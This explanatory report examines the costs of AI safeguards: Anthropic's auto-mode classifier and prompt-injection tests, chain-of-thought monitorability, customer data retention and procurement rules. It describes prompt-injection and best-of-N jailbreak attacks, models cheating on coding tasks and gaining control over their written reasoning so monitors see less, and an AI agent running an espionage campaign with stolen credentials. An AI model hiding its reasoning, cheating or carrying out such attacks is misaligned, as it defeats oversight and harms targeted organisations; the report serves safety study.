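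Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared the attacks that worked, and Anthropic improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then ran a second set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The improved classifier caught about half of those that the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. Over both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. This slightly overstates the improvement because it includes the attacks Anthropic had worked on, but the classifier also improved on the new attacks.

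For a comparison with OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs. It wrote 72 prompt injection scenarios and ran each one ten times, with these results:

| Agent and model | Attacks that succeeded with an automatic reviewer | Attacks that succeeded without one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) | 0% | 0.09% on average |
| Codex (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 5.83% | 19.03% |

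Anthropic presented this as a success for auto mode, but the test provides little evidence about its classifier. If each of the three Claude models faced all 720 attempts, 0.09% is two successful attacks in 2,160, so the models resisted almost every attack before the classifier was needed. The competitor's Codex provides better evidence for automatic review, because its Auto-review mode reduced successful attacks by more than two thirds.

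The comparison between the companies also calls for some caution. Trajectory Labs developed the attacks against an older Claude model, Opus 4.7, and kept the scenarios from Anthropic. It connected both agents to a browser through its own software, so the test left out the safeguards in each company's browser extension. The results may already have been out of date when Anthropic published them, because OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review the week before.

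### From preview to default

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced the feature as a preview for one type of plan and warned that it might slightly affect cost and latency. Anthropic then extended it to more users in steps, recorded in release notes such as *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Customers | Status of auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| 24 March | Team plan | Optional preview |
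| 18–22 May | Pro plan, for individuals | Optional |
| 1–5 June | Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms | Optional |
| 10 July | All users | Optional, no longer a preview |
| 14 August | Pro, Max and Team plans | Default for new sessions |
| After 24 September | All plans, including Enterprise | Default for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor |

Some customers had wanted such a feature before it existed. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's site, describes Nuro, which develops self-driving technology. Nuro's engineers hated the prompts, but its security and legal staff considered bypass mode too dangerous. Kai Zhou, an engineer there, had started building a substitute in which a small model approved routine actions and sent the rest to a person, but dropped it when auto mode arrived.

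Anthropic reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the old default. It also reports that, within Team and Enterprise customers that adopted auto mode, its users complete about 25% more pull requests. But heavy users of coding agents had the most reason to choose auto mode, so these users might have produced more anyway. The number of pull requests also doesn't measure their quality or size.

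The payroll company Gusto found that about 10% of its sessions since mid-May included a block. Anthropic cites this as evidence that the classifier is useful, but false positives alone could produce a similar figure. At a false positive rate of 0.4%, a session in which the classifier checks 25 harmless actions would have about a 10% chance of at least one wrongful block.

These customers still review some work by hand. An engineer at Gusto switches out of auto mode when working on live infrastructure, and Zhou checks each code review before it goes to a colleague. A platform manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve emails or messages to other people. Anthropic also recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

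At first, customers paid for the extra tokens that the classifier used. *Claude Code Auto Mode*, a user's notes on the feature, explains that each check sent part of the conversation to this second model and counted towards the user's usage. Anthropic dropped the charge for individuals and small teams on 7 August, a week before it changed their default. On 19 September it did the same for Enterprise, API and cloud customers, again before changing the default, though it still bills them for a fallback. Anthropic hasn't published the overhead as a percentage. It can recover the cost if customers who pay by usage leave their agents running for longer.

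Large customers got the new default later. In August Anthropic planned to extend it to them within about a month, after notifying their administrators. In late September the documentation still listed manual approval as the starting mode for Enterprise and API customers. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* now lists auto mode as the starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283, which came out after 24 September. Administrators can set a different default or disable auto mode.

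Ganglani (2026), in *Claude Code 2.0 New Rules*, complained in November that hardly anyone had noticed the change. A team that had updated the software without touching its permission settings might now have an agent that edits files and runs commands without asking, even though nobody on the team had agreed to it. This reduces protection for a team that read its permission prompts, but auto mode may be stricter for a team that had built up broad approval rules, because it ignores rules that would let the agent run arbitrary code.

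The new default applies to users who never chose a starting mode, most of whom had been getting prompts. It didn't automatically reach the people Anthropic had designed auto mode for. On the individual and Team plans, users who had set bypass mode as their default are asked once whether to switch, and keep bypass mode if they decline.

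## Keeping a model's reasoning readable

Anthropic's auto mode classifier never sees a coding agent's explanations, but another kind of monitor reads the notes a model writes while it works out what to do. Monitors can often learn more from these notes than from the model's actions. Developers have given up almost nothing to get them, because models couldn't solve hard problems without writing them. Newer models depend less on such notes. OpenAI has described what a developer could give up to keep a model's reasoning readable, but no firm is known to have accepted a measured loss in performance, speed or money to do so.

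### A by-product of how the models work

A language model can do only a limited amount of computation in a single step. To solve a hard problem, it writes down intermediate results, takes them back in as input and continues from there (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). Researchers call this text the chain of thought.

A second model can read the scratchpad and look for signs of misbehaviour. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) showed that such a monitor could catch OpenAI's o3-mini cheating on coding tasks, even when the monitor was the weaker model. Reading the scratchpad could work far better than watching only the model's actions and outputs.

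In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk by an OpenAI researcher, Korbak (2025) attributed the readability of models' reasoning to luck. The models have to write out their reasoning on difficult tasks, and they struggle to leave things out even when told to. Korbak listed four ways this luck could end: the text could drift away from ordinary English, developers could train on it directly, other training could affect it indirectly, or new designs could reason in numbers instead of words.

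### The price of keeping it

Developers can help keep a model's reasoning readable by not training on the reasoning itself. If a developer penalised a model for writing about cheating, the model might stop writing about it and go on cheating. OpenAI therefore tries to reward only results, according to *An Alien Mind*, an essay by the company's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026). The model then has no direct incentive to disguise its reasoning, but OpenAI loses a way to correct reasoning it dislikes.

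OpenAI also hid the notes from users when it launched its first reasoning model, o1-preview. Pachocki says this was meant to protect the notes from pressure to supervise them. Presumably, users who could read the notes would have complained about them, and the company would have been tempted to train the model to write nicer ones. The disadvantage fell mostly on customers, who couldn't check how the model had reached its answer. Hiding the notes also helped OpenAI by making the model's reasoning harder for rivals to copy, which Pachocki calls a secondary reason.

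A developer might also have to forgo some efficient designs. A model with recurrent depth, for example, processes the same text several times before it writes the next token, so it can do more reasoning without writing it down. Even with an ordinary design, shorter written reasoning saves compute but leaves a monitor less to read.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) examined the trade-off between compute and readability. The company defined monitorability as how well a monitor can predict properties of a model's behaviour, and built 13 evaluations to measure it. In some, researchers change the task, for example by adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can tell from the reasoning that the change affected the answer. In others, experts list the possible ways to solve a problem, and the monitor has to identify the one the model used. The rest test whether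 the monitor can predict a measurable property of the result, such as whether the model cheated.

In almost every setting, monitors that could read a model's reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only its actions and outputs. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. The team then trained models whose pretraining compute differed by a factor of 100, gave them all the same reinforcement learning tasks, and ran each at several levels of reasoning effort. A small model that reasoned at length could perform as well as a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor.

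OpenAI uses the term "monitorability tax" for two different drawbacks of switching to the smaller model. One is the extra compute the small model needs to match the large one. The other is the capability a firm loses by not spending that extra compute on the large model. The invented example below shows the difference. It uses the rule of thumb that compute is proportional to a model's size times the number of tokens it writes.

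| Option (invented figures) | Parameters | Tokens per answer | Relative compute | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, brief reasoning | 100 billion | 1,000 | 100 | 70% |
| Small model, long reasoning | 20 billion | 8,000 | 160 | 70% |
| Large model, somewhat longer reasoning | 100 billion | 1,600 | 160 | 73% |

The small model uses 60% more compute than the first option to get the same score. It uses no more compute than the third option but scores three points lower. It may also be slow. Even if it writes each token five times as fast as the large model, its answers take 60% longer than the large model's brief ones. OpenAI left waiting time out of its analysis.

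The size of the tax is harder to determine. OpenAI marks compute multipliers on a chart for a few examples, but its announcement gives no overall percentage to compare with the 1% for Anthropic's newer classifiers. OpenAI describes the loss of capability only as "small". It based that judgement on one training run per model, and the medium-sized model's result was well off the trend. The capability tests covered the same subjects as the training (mathematics, science and coding), so a firm might lose more capability on other work.

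Questioning the model afterwards may be cheaper. The team asked models that had already answered whether they had used a hint or done "something sketchy", and let the monitor read the reasoning behind their replies to these questions. This generally improved monitoring, especially when the model had reasoned little the first time. The replies alone helped less, because the models revealed more in their reasoning than they told the user. These results are preliminary, but a developer could save the extra questions for suspicious cases, much as Anthropic's cheap first stage sends only some traffic to its main classifier.

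### Why the free version is wearing out

In December 2025 OpenAI found that reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability in the two large training runs it examined. It was still optimistic in March 2026, when it published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. This struggle helps monitoring because a model that can't control its chain of thought will find it hard to hide anything there.

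Eight months later OpenAI was more worried. Its paper *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) tracked two indirect measures: how much a model can do without written reasoning, and how well it can control that reasoning when told to. Models could do more without written reasoning as they got better at predicting text in pretraining, and with some changes in architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase their control over their reasoning. The paper calls both measures imperfect but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up.

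The change was already visible in GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a LessWrong post, quotes figures from the model's system card. In one test of medium-length reasoning, Astra followed instructions about how to write its notes 60.9% of the time. Two earlier models did so far less often: GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% of cases and GPT-5.5 Thinking in only 1.7%. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for the UK's AI Security Institute, reports more broadly that many of the properties that make oversight possible are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

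If better pretraining is a main cause, keeping reasoning readable could mean giving up a lot of performance. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that improvements in text prediction consistently increase what models can do without writing out their reasoning. Holding back pretraining would lose a developer much of the improvement its customers are waiting for, whereas not grading the written reasoning only rules out one training technique.

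Extra training might be a cheaper remedy. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a stage added at the end of training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its own output. They measure this with mutual information, which in its standard form is:

information in the reasoning = uncertainty about the output before reading − uncertainty after reading

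Suppose a monitor gives a harmful answer a 50% chance before reading the notes, which is one bit of uncertainty. If reading the notes always leaves it 90% sure one way or the other, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the notes carry 0.53 bits of information. The extra training improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor, and also in models they had not altered this way.

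A developer would bear the cost of this stage once per model instead of on every request. But the stage puts training pressure on the reasoning, which OpenAI's rule is meant to prevent. Bakker and Anwar reply that their reward uses no monitor, so the model isn't being trained to satisfy one. It is not yet known whether that distinction holds in the largest models. If it doesn't, a developer who relied on it could end up with reasoning that looks informative but isn't.

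### Promises and practice

In July 2025, researchers from several laboratories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, published *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), which recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability. This was a modest request from individual researchers, who couldn't commit their employers to anything expensive. The paper also warned that models that reason in numbers instead of words "naturally limit our visibility" into their thinking.

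OpenAI did a fair amount of the measuring and reporting. Besides its December study, it released test data and code in April 2026, added monitorability results to the system cards of several earlier models, and invited other developers to report theirs. According to *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026), the EU's code of practice calls for developers to file with the AI Office what the researchers had asked them to report.

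Developers can grade a model's reasoning by accident, even after promising not to. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* reports that the automated graders in some of OpenAI's training had access to the reasoning of the models they were scoring. Anthropic had made the same mistake with several models, including Mythos. OpenAI presented evidence that the error had not damaged monitorability, and the reviewer mostly agreed with its analysis. Keeping reasoning out of grading therefore takes engineering work and checks, even if the developer never wanted to grade it.

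Astra was a harder test of OpenAI's commitment. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that the model was less monitorable than its predecessors, but released it anyway. The company said it remained committed to monitorability and would "not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model's alignment holds in new situations. *Astra is hard to monitor* objects that the promise is vague and gives no number for the limit. A company that sets the limit after seeing the results can always choose one it hasn't reached.

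The model's architecture caused more alarm than its test results. The Information, a technology news site, reported that Astra used recurrent depth and performed better because of it. According to Hashim, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said that this, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Within hours, Pachocki replied that the depth of computation in OpenAI's models was still within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and that the decline in monitorability had other causes. He wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability" in which rivals abandoned restraint because they wrongly thought OpenAI had.

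That shallow depth is the closest known example of a developer accepting a loss to keep reasoning readable. *Astra is hard to monitor* suggests that OpenAI uses far less recurrence than it could, partly to protect readable reasoning. If so, the company gave up some performance. But there is no public figure for the loss, and the depth may be shallow because deeper versions are hard to train. The other possible examples are weaker. Hiding the notes also protected OpenAI from imitators, and the 20% overhead of its internal monitoring comes from reading the notes and actions, not from keeping the notes readable. The reported reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra did not include unreadable reasoning. No developer is known to have sold a smaller, slower model because its reasoning was easier to check.

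OpenAI has its own reasons to keep its models' reasoning readable despite the drawbacks. Pachocki calls reading the reasoning the company's "primary bet" for checking whether its alignment methods work, and expects progress in AI to depend increasingly on confidence in monitoring. Outside investigators also relied heavily on the reasoning to work out what OpenAI's agents had done in the Hugging Face incident. But customers who never see the reasoning won't pay extra to have it readable, and much of the benefit goes to people outside the company. *Astra is hard to monitor* therefore predicts that developers will sacrifice too much readability by default, and favours a shared commitment to preserving it.

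Some of OpenAI's own staff doubt that keeping reasoning readable is worth the sacrifice. Joshua Achiam argued that readable reasoning was always too fragile to serve as a long-term backstop, and that the industry shouldn't coordinate around it. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that developers shouldn't break a safeguard early just because it will eventually fail, when they have no replacement. Achiam's point weakens the case for a major long-term commitment, such as giving up a whole family of architectures. It is a much weaker objection to running a smaller model for longer on a few dangerous tasks, because a developer could stop as soon as it had a better option. draganover writes that both OpenAI and Anthropic are already discussing how to move beyond monitoring the chain of thought.

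## What companies that buy AI will accept

Large businesses can bargain with an AI developer in a way that individual users can't. In June 2026 Anthropic began keeping business customers' prompts for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests. Many customers found this hard to accept, and within three months Anthropic offered them an exemption and a new design. According to Anthropic, these customers minded the monitoring much less than letting another company hold their data. Surveys of business customers mostly miss such distinctions because their questions are about safety in general.

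### What the surveys ask

The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed about 500 organisations in December 2025 and January 2026 for its *State of AI trust in 2026*. The respondents were responsible for, or had expertise in, AI governance, risk or investment. McKinsey scored their answers on its own four-level scale of "responsible AI" maturity. The average rose from 2.0 to 2.3 in a year, but only about a third of organisations reached level three in strategy, governance or the control of AI agents.

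These scores are weak evidence of whether a company gives up performance, speed or money for safeguards. Organisations that had made someone clearly accountable for responsible AI averaged 2.6, compared with 1.8 for those that hadn't, but a company can appoint such a person without slowing any of its systems. McKinsey's question about mitigation is more useful. In almost every category, fewer respondents were working to reduce a risk than considered it relevant, and the gap was especially wide for personal privacy and for copyright and similar infringements. The victims of both are often outside the company, so self-interest may explain part of the gap. But nearly 60% of respondents also named a lack of knowledge and training as the main barrier.

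Organisations that invest at least $25 million in responsible AI are far more likely to report that AI has a large effect on their profits, according to McKinsey, which sells advice on the subject. McKinsey argues from this that the spending does not hold back innovation. But companies that can spend that much are probably big and already heavy users of AI, so the spending may not have caused the profits.

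Deloitte surveyed 3,235 business and IT leaders in 24 countries, all involved in their organisations' AI programmes, and published the results in January 2026. Only 21% said they had a mature governance model for AI agents, while 74% expected to use agents at least moderately by 2027. At least 53% therefore expected to use agents but did not yet have mature governance, though some may have planned to build it by then. Deloitte counts limits on what agents may decide alone, real-time monitoring and audit trails as part of mature governance. Some of these safeguards would slow an agent down, but respondents rated their governance as a whole, so the 21% figure doesn't show how many use each one.

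Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (2026) reports on a survey of 2,700 decision-makers in 28 countries, commissioned by the software company SAS. Nearly 90% said AI agents played some part in their organisation's decisions, but only 66% said they trusted such agents.

The research firm EMA came closest to asking what companies give up for AI safeguards. Its white paper, *The State of AI Friction*, summarises an April 2026 survey of 152 IT and security leaders and names no sponsor. About 83% said that security or compliance reviews had delayed AI projects, in most cases by a month or longer. More than 80% said they had at least occasionally deployed an agent in a "diminished state" because of security concerns. These companies did give up time and capability, which the other surveys can't show. But a company that restricted one agent once would count towards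 the 80%, and the delays may partly reflect slow paperwork. The white paper also treats the reviews as friction, so it isn't neutral on whether they were worth the delay.

None of these results shows how much speed, capability or money a company would give up for a particular protection. In its watermark survey, OpenAI at least asked users what they would do if a rival had no watermark. For business customers, the dispute over data retention is better evidence, because companies had to decide whether to use a better model on terms they disliked.

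### Why Anthropic wanted to keep prompts

Developers commonly keep business customers' prompts for a short time to check for misuse. OpenAI keeps them for up to 30 days by default, according to its developer documentation. Customers who handle sensitive material can apply for zero data retention, meaning the developer doesn't keep their prompts or the model's answers after processing a request.

Anthropic offered zero retention too, but withdrew it for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at their launch. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. One of its examples is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request and hopes that one gets through. Suppose each variation has a 0.5% chance. The chance that at least one of 300 works is:

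1 − 0.995³⁰⁰ ≈ 78%

If one account asks the same question 300 times in a month, a classifier that checks each request separately may block 298 of them and never connect them to the two it missed. A system that can review the whole month's traffic detects the repetition.

Espionage and extortion campaigns are even harder to recognise from single requests. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation that Anthropic documented in September, which was directed against roughly 50 organisations. An AI agent assigned parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen passwords and keys from one session to the next.

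By default, no Anthropic staff could read the stored prompts. A small group of approved reviewers could read them through a controlled process, for example after an automated system had flagged something, and a log recorded each access. Anthropic deleted the data after 30 days unless a system had flagged it or the law required the company to keep it.

The rule changed nothing for users of Claude's consumer plans or for businesses without a zero-retention agreement, because Anthropic already stored their data. The affected businesses had to switch retention on for each workspace where they wanted the new models. Those using Microsoft's cloud had to set up a separate subscription.

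### How customers responded

Storing prompts created legal and administrative difficulties for the affected customers. It doesn't make a model slower or less capable, and they could have kept using older Claude models on their existing terms. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports customers saying that a business that lets a new supplier hold its data may have to notify all its own customers and update their contracts. Many businesses also work under rules about who may read certain documents, such as privileged legal material or drug-safety reports. For them, a review by an Anthropic employee could be a problem even if the employee was careful and the review caught a real attack.

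The day after the launch, Reuters' *Microsoft limits employee use of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 over data retention* (2026) cited a report by The Verge that Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of the model because of the new data retention requirement. Meanwhile, Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub was selling access to Fable 5 through its coding assistant, Copilot. GitHub (2026) told customers that Fable 5, unlike the other Claude models it offered, required data retention. GitHub suspended access three days later, when Anthropic withdrew the model under the US export order, so there was little time to see how many Copilot customers would accept the terms.

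Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes a risk report from August in which Anthropic called data retention essential but predicted that it would be unpopular. The company also wrote that retention posed "real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)". This is unusually direct evidence on whether firms adopt safeguards that their rivals don't share. Anthropic adopted one despite foreseeing the risk to its business, then began to make exceptions for the customers with the most bargaining power.

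OpenAI announced an alternative on 19 August. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that some recent models had required customers to let their provider store sensitive content. OpenAI promises that its own system, Private Safety Processing, will avoid this. The next day, as The Stack reported, Sholto Douglas of Anthropic appeared to confirm that Anthropic was preparing something similar. Douglas said the company had been working on the system with more than 100 customers, so OpenAI's offer can't have prompted the design, though it may have hurried the announcement. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that Anthropic earned most of its revenue from businesses.

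### Moving the data to the customer

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards at the start of September. The customer stores its prompts and the model's answers in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems search a rolling window of this traffic for signs of stolen passwords and keys, or of serious misuse such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. When they find something, they send the customer's security team what Anthropic calls a Safety Case. The case contains no prompts or answers, so the team has to look those up in its own storage. Pogorelec reports that if the customer reaches Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, the cloud provider runs the monitoring and the data never leaves its environment.

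OpenAI's system is similar, but the company also receives a limited signal. It learns the type and severity of a suspected problem and can use this to decide whether to act against the account. It sees the content only if the customer chooses to share it. (Both OpenAI's zero-retention terms and its new system make an exception for images that may show child sexual abuse.)

The two companies' arrangements differ mainly in who holds the data and who may read it:

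| Arrangement | Who stores prompts and answers | Who can read flagged content |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's June rule | Anthropic or the cloud provider, for 30 days | Approved reviewers |
| Anthropic's interim exemption | Nobody, after processing | Nobody |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with all options on | The customer | The customer's staff |
| OpenAI, zero retention with Private Safety Processing | The customer | The customer's staff |
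| OpenAI, Private Retention | OpenAI, encrypted | Nobody, unless the law requires it |
| OpenAI, Safety Retention | OpenAI | OpenAI's reviewers |

The last two rows show that OpenAI's promise has limits. OpenAI can make a model ineligible for zero retention for particular customers after notifying them in writing. It can also impose Safety Retention, which allows human review, if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. OpenAI can therefore require retention for some customers, whereas Anthropic required it for every customer using a whole class of models.

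Anthropic doesn't charge for its new safeguards and says they don't change the model's behaviour or usage limits. Customers pay their cloud providers to store and move the data, but for text this should cost very little. A company that sends Claude a billion tokens a day, or about 4 gigabytes of text, would accumulate 120 gigabytes in thirty days. Storing that much at a few cents per gigabyte costs less than $10 a month, while processing it at Fable 5.1's list price of $10 per million input tokens costs $300,000. Transfer fees add something, and much of the text may qualify for a lower token price, but storage would still be a negligible part of the total.

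The larger expense is staff time, since the customer's own people now investigate the alerts. Many customers wanted this because their staff already have the training and permission to read the documents. Anthropic restored monitoring by letting customers do work it had planned to do itself. The payments company Stripe said the arrangement would let it use Anthropic's most advanced models while keeping the conversation logs in its own environment. Under the adoption rule set out at the start, this counts as unlocked revenue. However, Anthropic chose which companies to quote and had no reason to include any that still refused.

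Business customers will also pay for some protections that serve their own needs. OpenAI charges 10% more to run its newer models through endpoints that keep a customer's data in a specific region. It doesn't publish how many customers pay this, but the charge shows that the company expects some to.

### What the exemption gave up

The new system wasn't ready when Anthropic announced it. In the meantime, the company let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero retention. The system entered public beta in late November, nearly three months after the announcement, and still lacked support for Microsoft's cloud. Anthropic's *Covered Models* extends the exemption to the next model, Fable 5.2. The exemption is meant for a customer's own internal applications, though the makers of some products built on Claude can pass it on to their business customers. Anthropic can withdraw it at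 any time.

During that period, exempt customers used some of the most capable models on sale without the check that Anthropic had called essential, though real-time classifiers still screened each request. The missing check matters less if the exempt companies are well-run banks and hospitals that are unlikely to attack anyone. But Anthropic had given the theft of business customers' credentials as one reason for keeping data, and someone who stole an exempt bank's credentials would have benefited from the exemption too. Anthropic hasn't said how many customers were exempt or whether any misuse went unnoticed as a result.

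The permanent design has its own weakness, which is that the person who reads an alert works for the customer. This is fine if the attacker is an outsider or a junior employee, but less useful if the customer itself is the problem or if the person misusing the model also controls the alerts. Anthropic's automated enforcement still applies, and Anthropic could in principle cut off an account without reading its prompts. It may also be harder to link the parts of an attack that runs through several customers' accounts when each customer keeps its own records.

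Customers without this bargaining power got less. The June rule still applied to non-enterprise subscribers using the same class of models. Even for businesses, 30-day retention remained the default, and customers must switch on each feature of the new system.

Anthropic took a similar approach to another restriction with Fable 5.1, when it stopped new API accounts from editing Claude's earlier turns in a conversation while keeping the record of its reasoning, because people could use such edits to copy the model's abilities. The change will break software for a small number of customers. To give customers time to adjust, Anthropic exempted existing accounts at first and will apply the rule to everyone with future models. It likewise made auto mode the default for enterprise customers later than for individuals.

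### Who pays for a supplier's safety work

The retention dispute was about harm that customers might suffer or cause through a model someone else had built. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models how much a supplier and the competing businesses that buy its language model would each spend to prevent such harm. The businesses in Tsoy's example are travel agencies whose chatbot might give travellers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking.

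The game has four stages:

1. The supplier decides how much safety training to give the model.
2. Each agency negotiates its fee with the supplier separately.
3. Each agency decides how much further safety training to do for its own version.
4. The agencies compete for travellers by choosing how much to sell.

Safety training lowers an agency's cost per sale because it prevents accidents that lead to fines or a bad reputation:

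c = a + b/n^β

Here *a* is the cost per sale with a perfectly trained model, *b* is the extra cost of accidents before any additional training, *n* is the amount of useful training data, and β is how quickly the model learns. Suppose *a* is $4, *b* is $1 and β is 0.5. A sale costs $5 when *n* is 1, the starting level. It costs $4.10 with 100 examples, $4.05 with 400 and $4.01 with 10,000, so most of the saving comes from the first 100 examples.

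An agency's own examples count in full because they match its business. The supplier's examples are more general, so N of them count as only N^ρ of the agency's own, where ρ is between 0 and 1. If ρ is 0.5, 10,000 of the supplier's examples count as 100 of an agency's own, and every agency benefits from them at the same time.

Competition makes the agencies spend more than would maximise the industry's total profit. An agency that lowers its costs alone can take bookings from its rivals. If all of them lower their costs together, nobody gains that advantage. For *m* agencies whose services are similar to degree γ (from 0 to 1), Tsoy's formulas give:

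gain from cutting costs alone ÷ gain per agency if all cut costs = (2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ)

With five agencies and γ at 0.5, the ratio is 2.33. If β is also 0.5, each agency aims for about 76% more safety training than would maximise the industry's profits. This isn't necessarily too much for society, because the agencies do slightly too little safety training once the benefits to travellers from lower prices and more bookings are included. That measure still leaves out the harm that accidents do to travellers.

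The supplier may also spend too little because its safety work makes the model more valuable to every agency, but the supplier gets back only the share of that value it wins in each negotiation. Suppose that share is half, the agencies pay by subscription, ρ is 0.5, and the agencies still do some training of their own. The supplier then does a quarter of the training that would maximise the industry's profits. Fees per token, which developers usually charge for API access, reduce the supplier's training further. The agencies would all be better off if they jointly paid the supplier to do more, but each one bargains alone and would rather let the others pay.

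Anthropic's customers partly got round this problem by working together. One of them was the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, whose members include the security chiefs of the largest US banks. But the customers used their joint influence to get a safeguard that suited them better, which isn't the same as paying for more safety. They could also turn to another supplier, while Tsoy's agencies have only one.

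Two assumptions limit how well the model applies to safety taxes. Tsoy assumes that more safety training never makes an AI less useful, reasoning that the agencies have already chosen the balance they want between safety and usefulness. The model therefore covers money spent on safety but not lost capability. It also leaves out catastrophic risks and covers only smaller errors that become steadily rarer with more training data. Bad legal advice hurts an agency's reputation, so *b* is large enough to affect its choices. But *b* would hardly reflect an externality such as an attack by a stranger who built a weapon with the AI's help.

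In the model, if a law sets a minimum level of safety for the agencies' finished products, nobody reduces their safety training, and a demanding minimum increases it. But in an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues (2025), with one supplier and one customer, weak regulation can make the product less safe.

An invented example shows how that could happen. Without a law, the supplier provides 6 units of safety and the customer adds 4, for a total of 10. A law then requires the customer's product to reach 8. The supplier cuts its contribution to 2 because it knows the customer must now make up the difference. The customer adds 6 to reach the legal minimum, and the total falls to 8.

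This can't happen in Tsoy's model, because customers already top up the supplier's work to a fixed level that suits them, so a legal minimum below that level changes nothing. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues using a simpler cost function and not modelling competition and bargaining directly. Neither model shows which outcome is more likely in practice, but a regulator could reduce the danger by setting requirements for the supplier as well as the customer. Tsoy's result also depends on perfect enforcement, and a very strict minimum could lead customers to give up the AI model or the supplier to leave the market.

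## Government purchasing rules, safety laws and insurance

Governments can require safeguards through contracts or laws. So far, American purchasing rules and state safety laws mostly make developers publish plans, keep records and report incidents, while letting them choose their own safeguards. The largest buyer, the US Defense Department, used its purchasing power to demand fewer restrictions. When Anthropic refused in February 2026, the government tried to cut the company off from federal agencies and defence contractors.

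### What federal buyers ask for

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued two memos on AI in April 2025. One covers how agencies use AI and sets minimum practices for "high-impact" systems, such as those that make decisions about people's rights or safety. According to the National Law Review's summary, agencies must ensure adequate human oversight, offer remedies or appeals to people affected, and stop or pause any high-impact system that doesn't comply. Human oversight can be very expensive because staff have to be trained, and it can delay decisions. But the agency is responsible for meeting these requirements, and it can waive the practices if it publishes the waiver with a justification. The companion memo on purchasing, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), asks agencies to buy trustworthy AI "in a timely and cost-effective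 manner".

Later guidance is about political bias. In July 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality", according to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025). OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires agencies to put both principles into every new contract for a language model, and into existing contracts where practicable. Vendors show compliance largely through documentation. According to Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025), agencies should request enough of it to assess how the vendor manages risk, but shouldn't demand sensitive data such as the model's parameters.

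The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, then wrote a standard clause for AI contracts. The first draft, in March 2026, would have affected safeguards directly. ARI's *Response to GSA Draft AI Procurement Clause* (2026), a comment letter, objected that vendors would have to grant the government an irrevocable licence to use their AI systems. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) adds that the licence covered "any lawful Government purpose" and that GSA pulled back from it in a June redraft.

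The final clause took effect on 19 October. Much of it protects government data, but it also covers how the model behaves. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports these duties and powers:

- The contractor must use "reasonable efforts" to make the model accurate and objective and have it acknowledge uncertainty.
- The contractor must tell the government within seven days of any material change that weakens the model's safety guardrails, increases bias or degrades its performance.
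- The government may test the model for safety, bias and other factors it chooses, and may suspend use at any time.

According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, contractors must also report material violations within 72 hours, and the clause overrides their own terms of service where the two conflict.

A contractor therefore has to report removing a classifier, and may also have to report adding one if the model becomes noticeably worse at the agency's work. The testing power doesn't specify any particular safeguard. An agency could use it to force a vendor to improve its safeguards, but could equally use it against a model that refuses too much.

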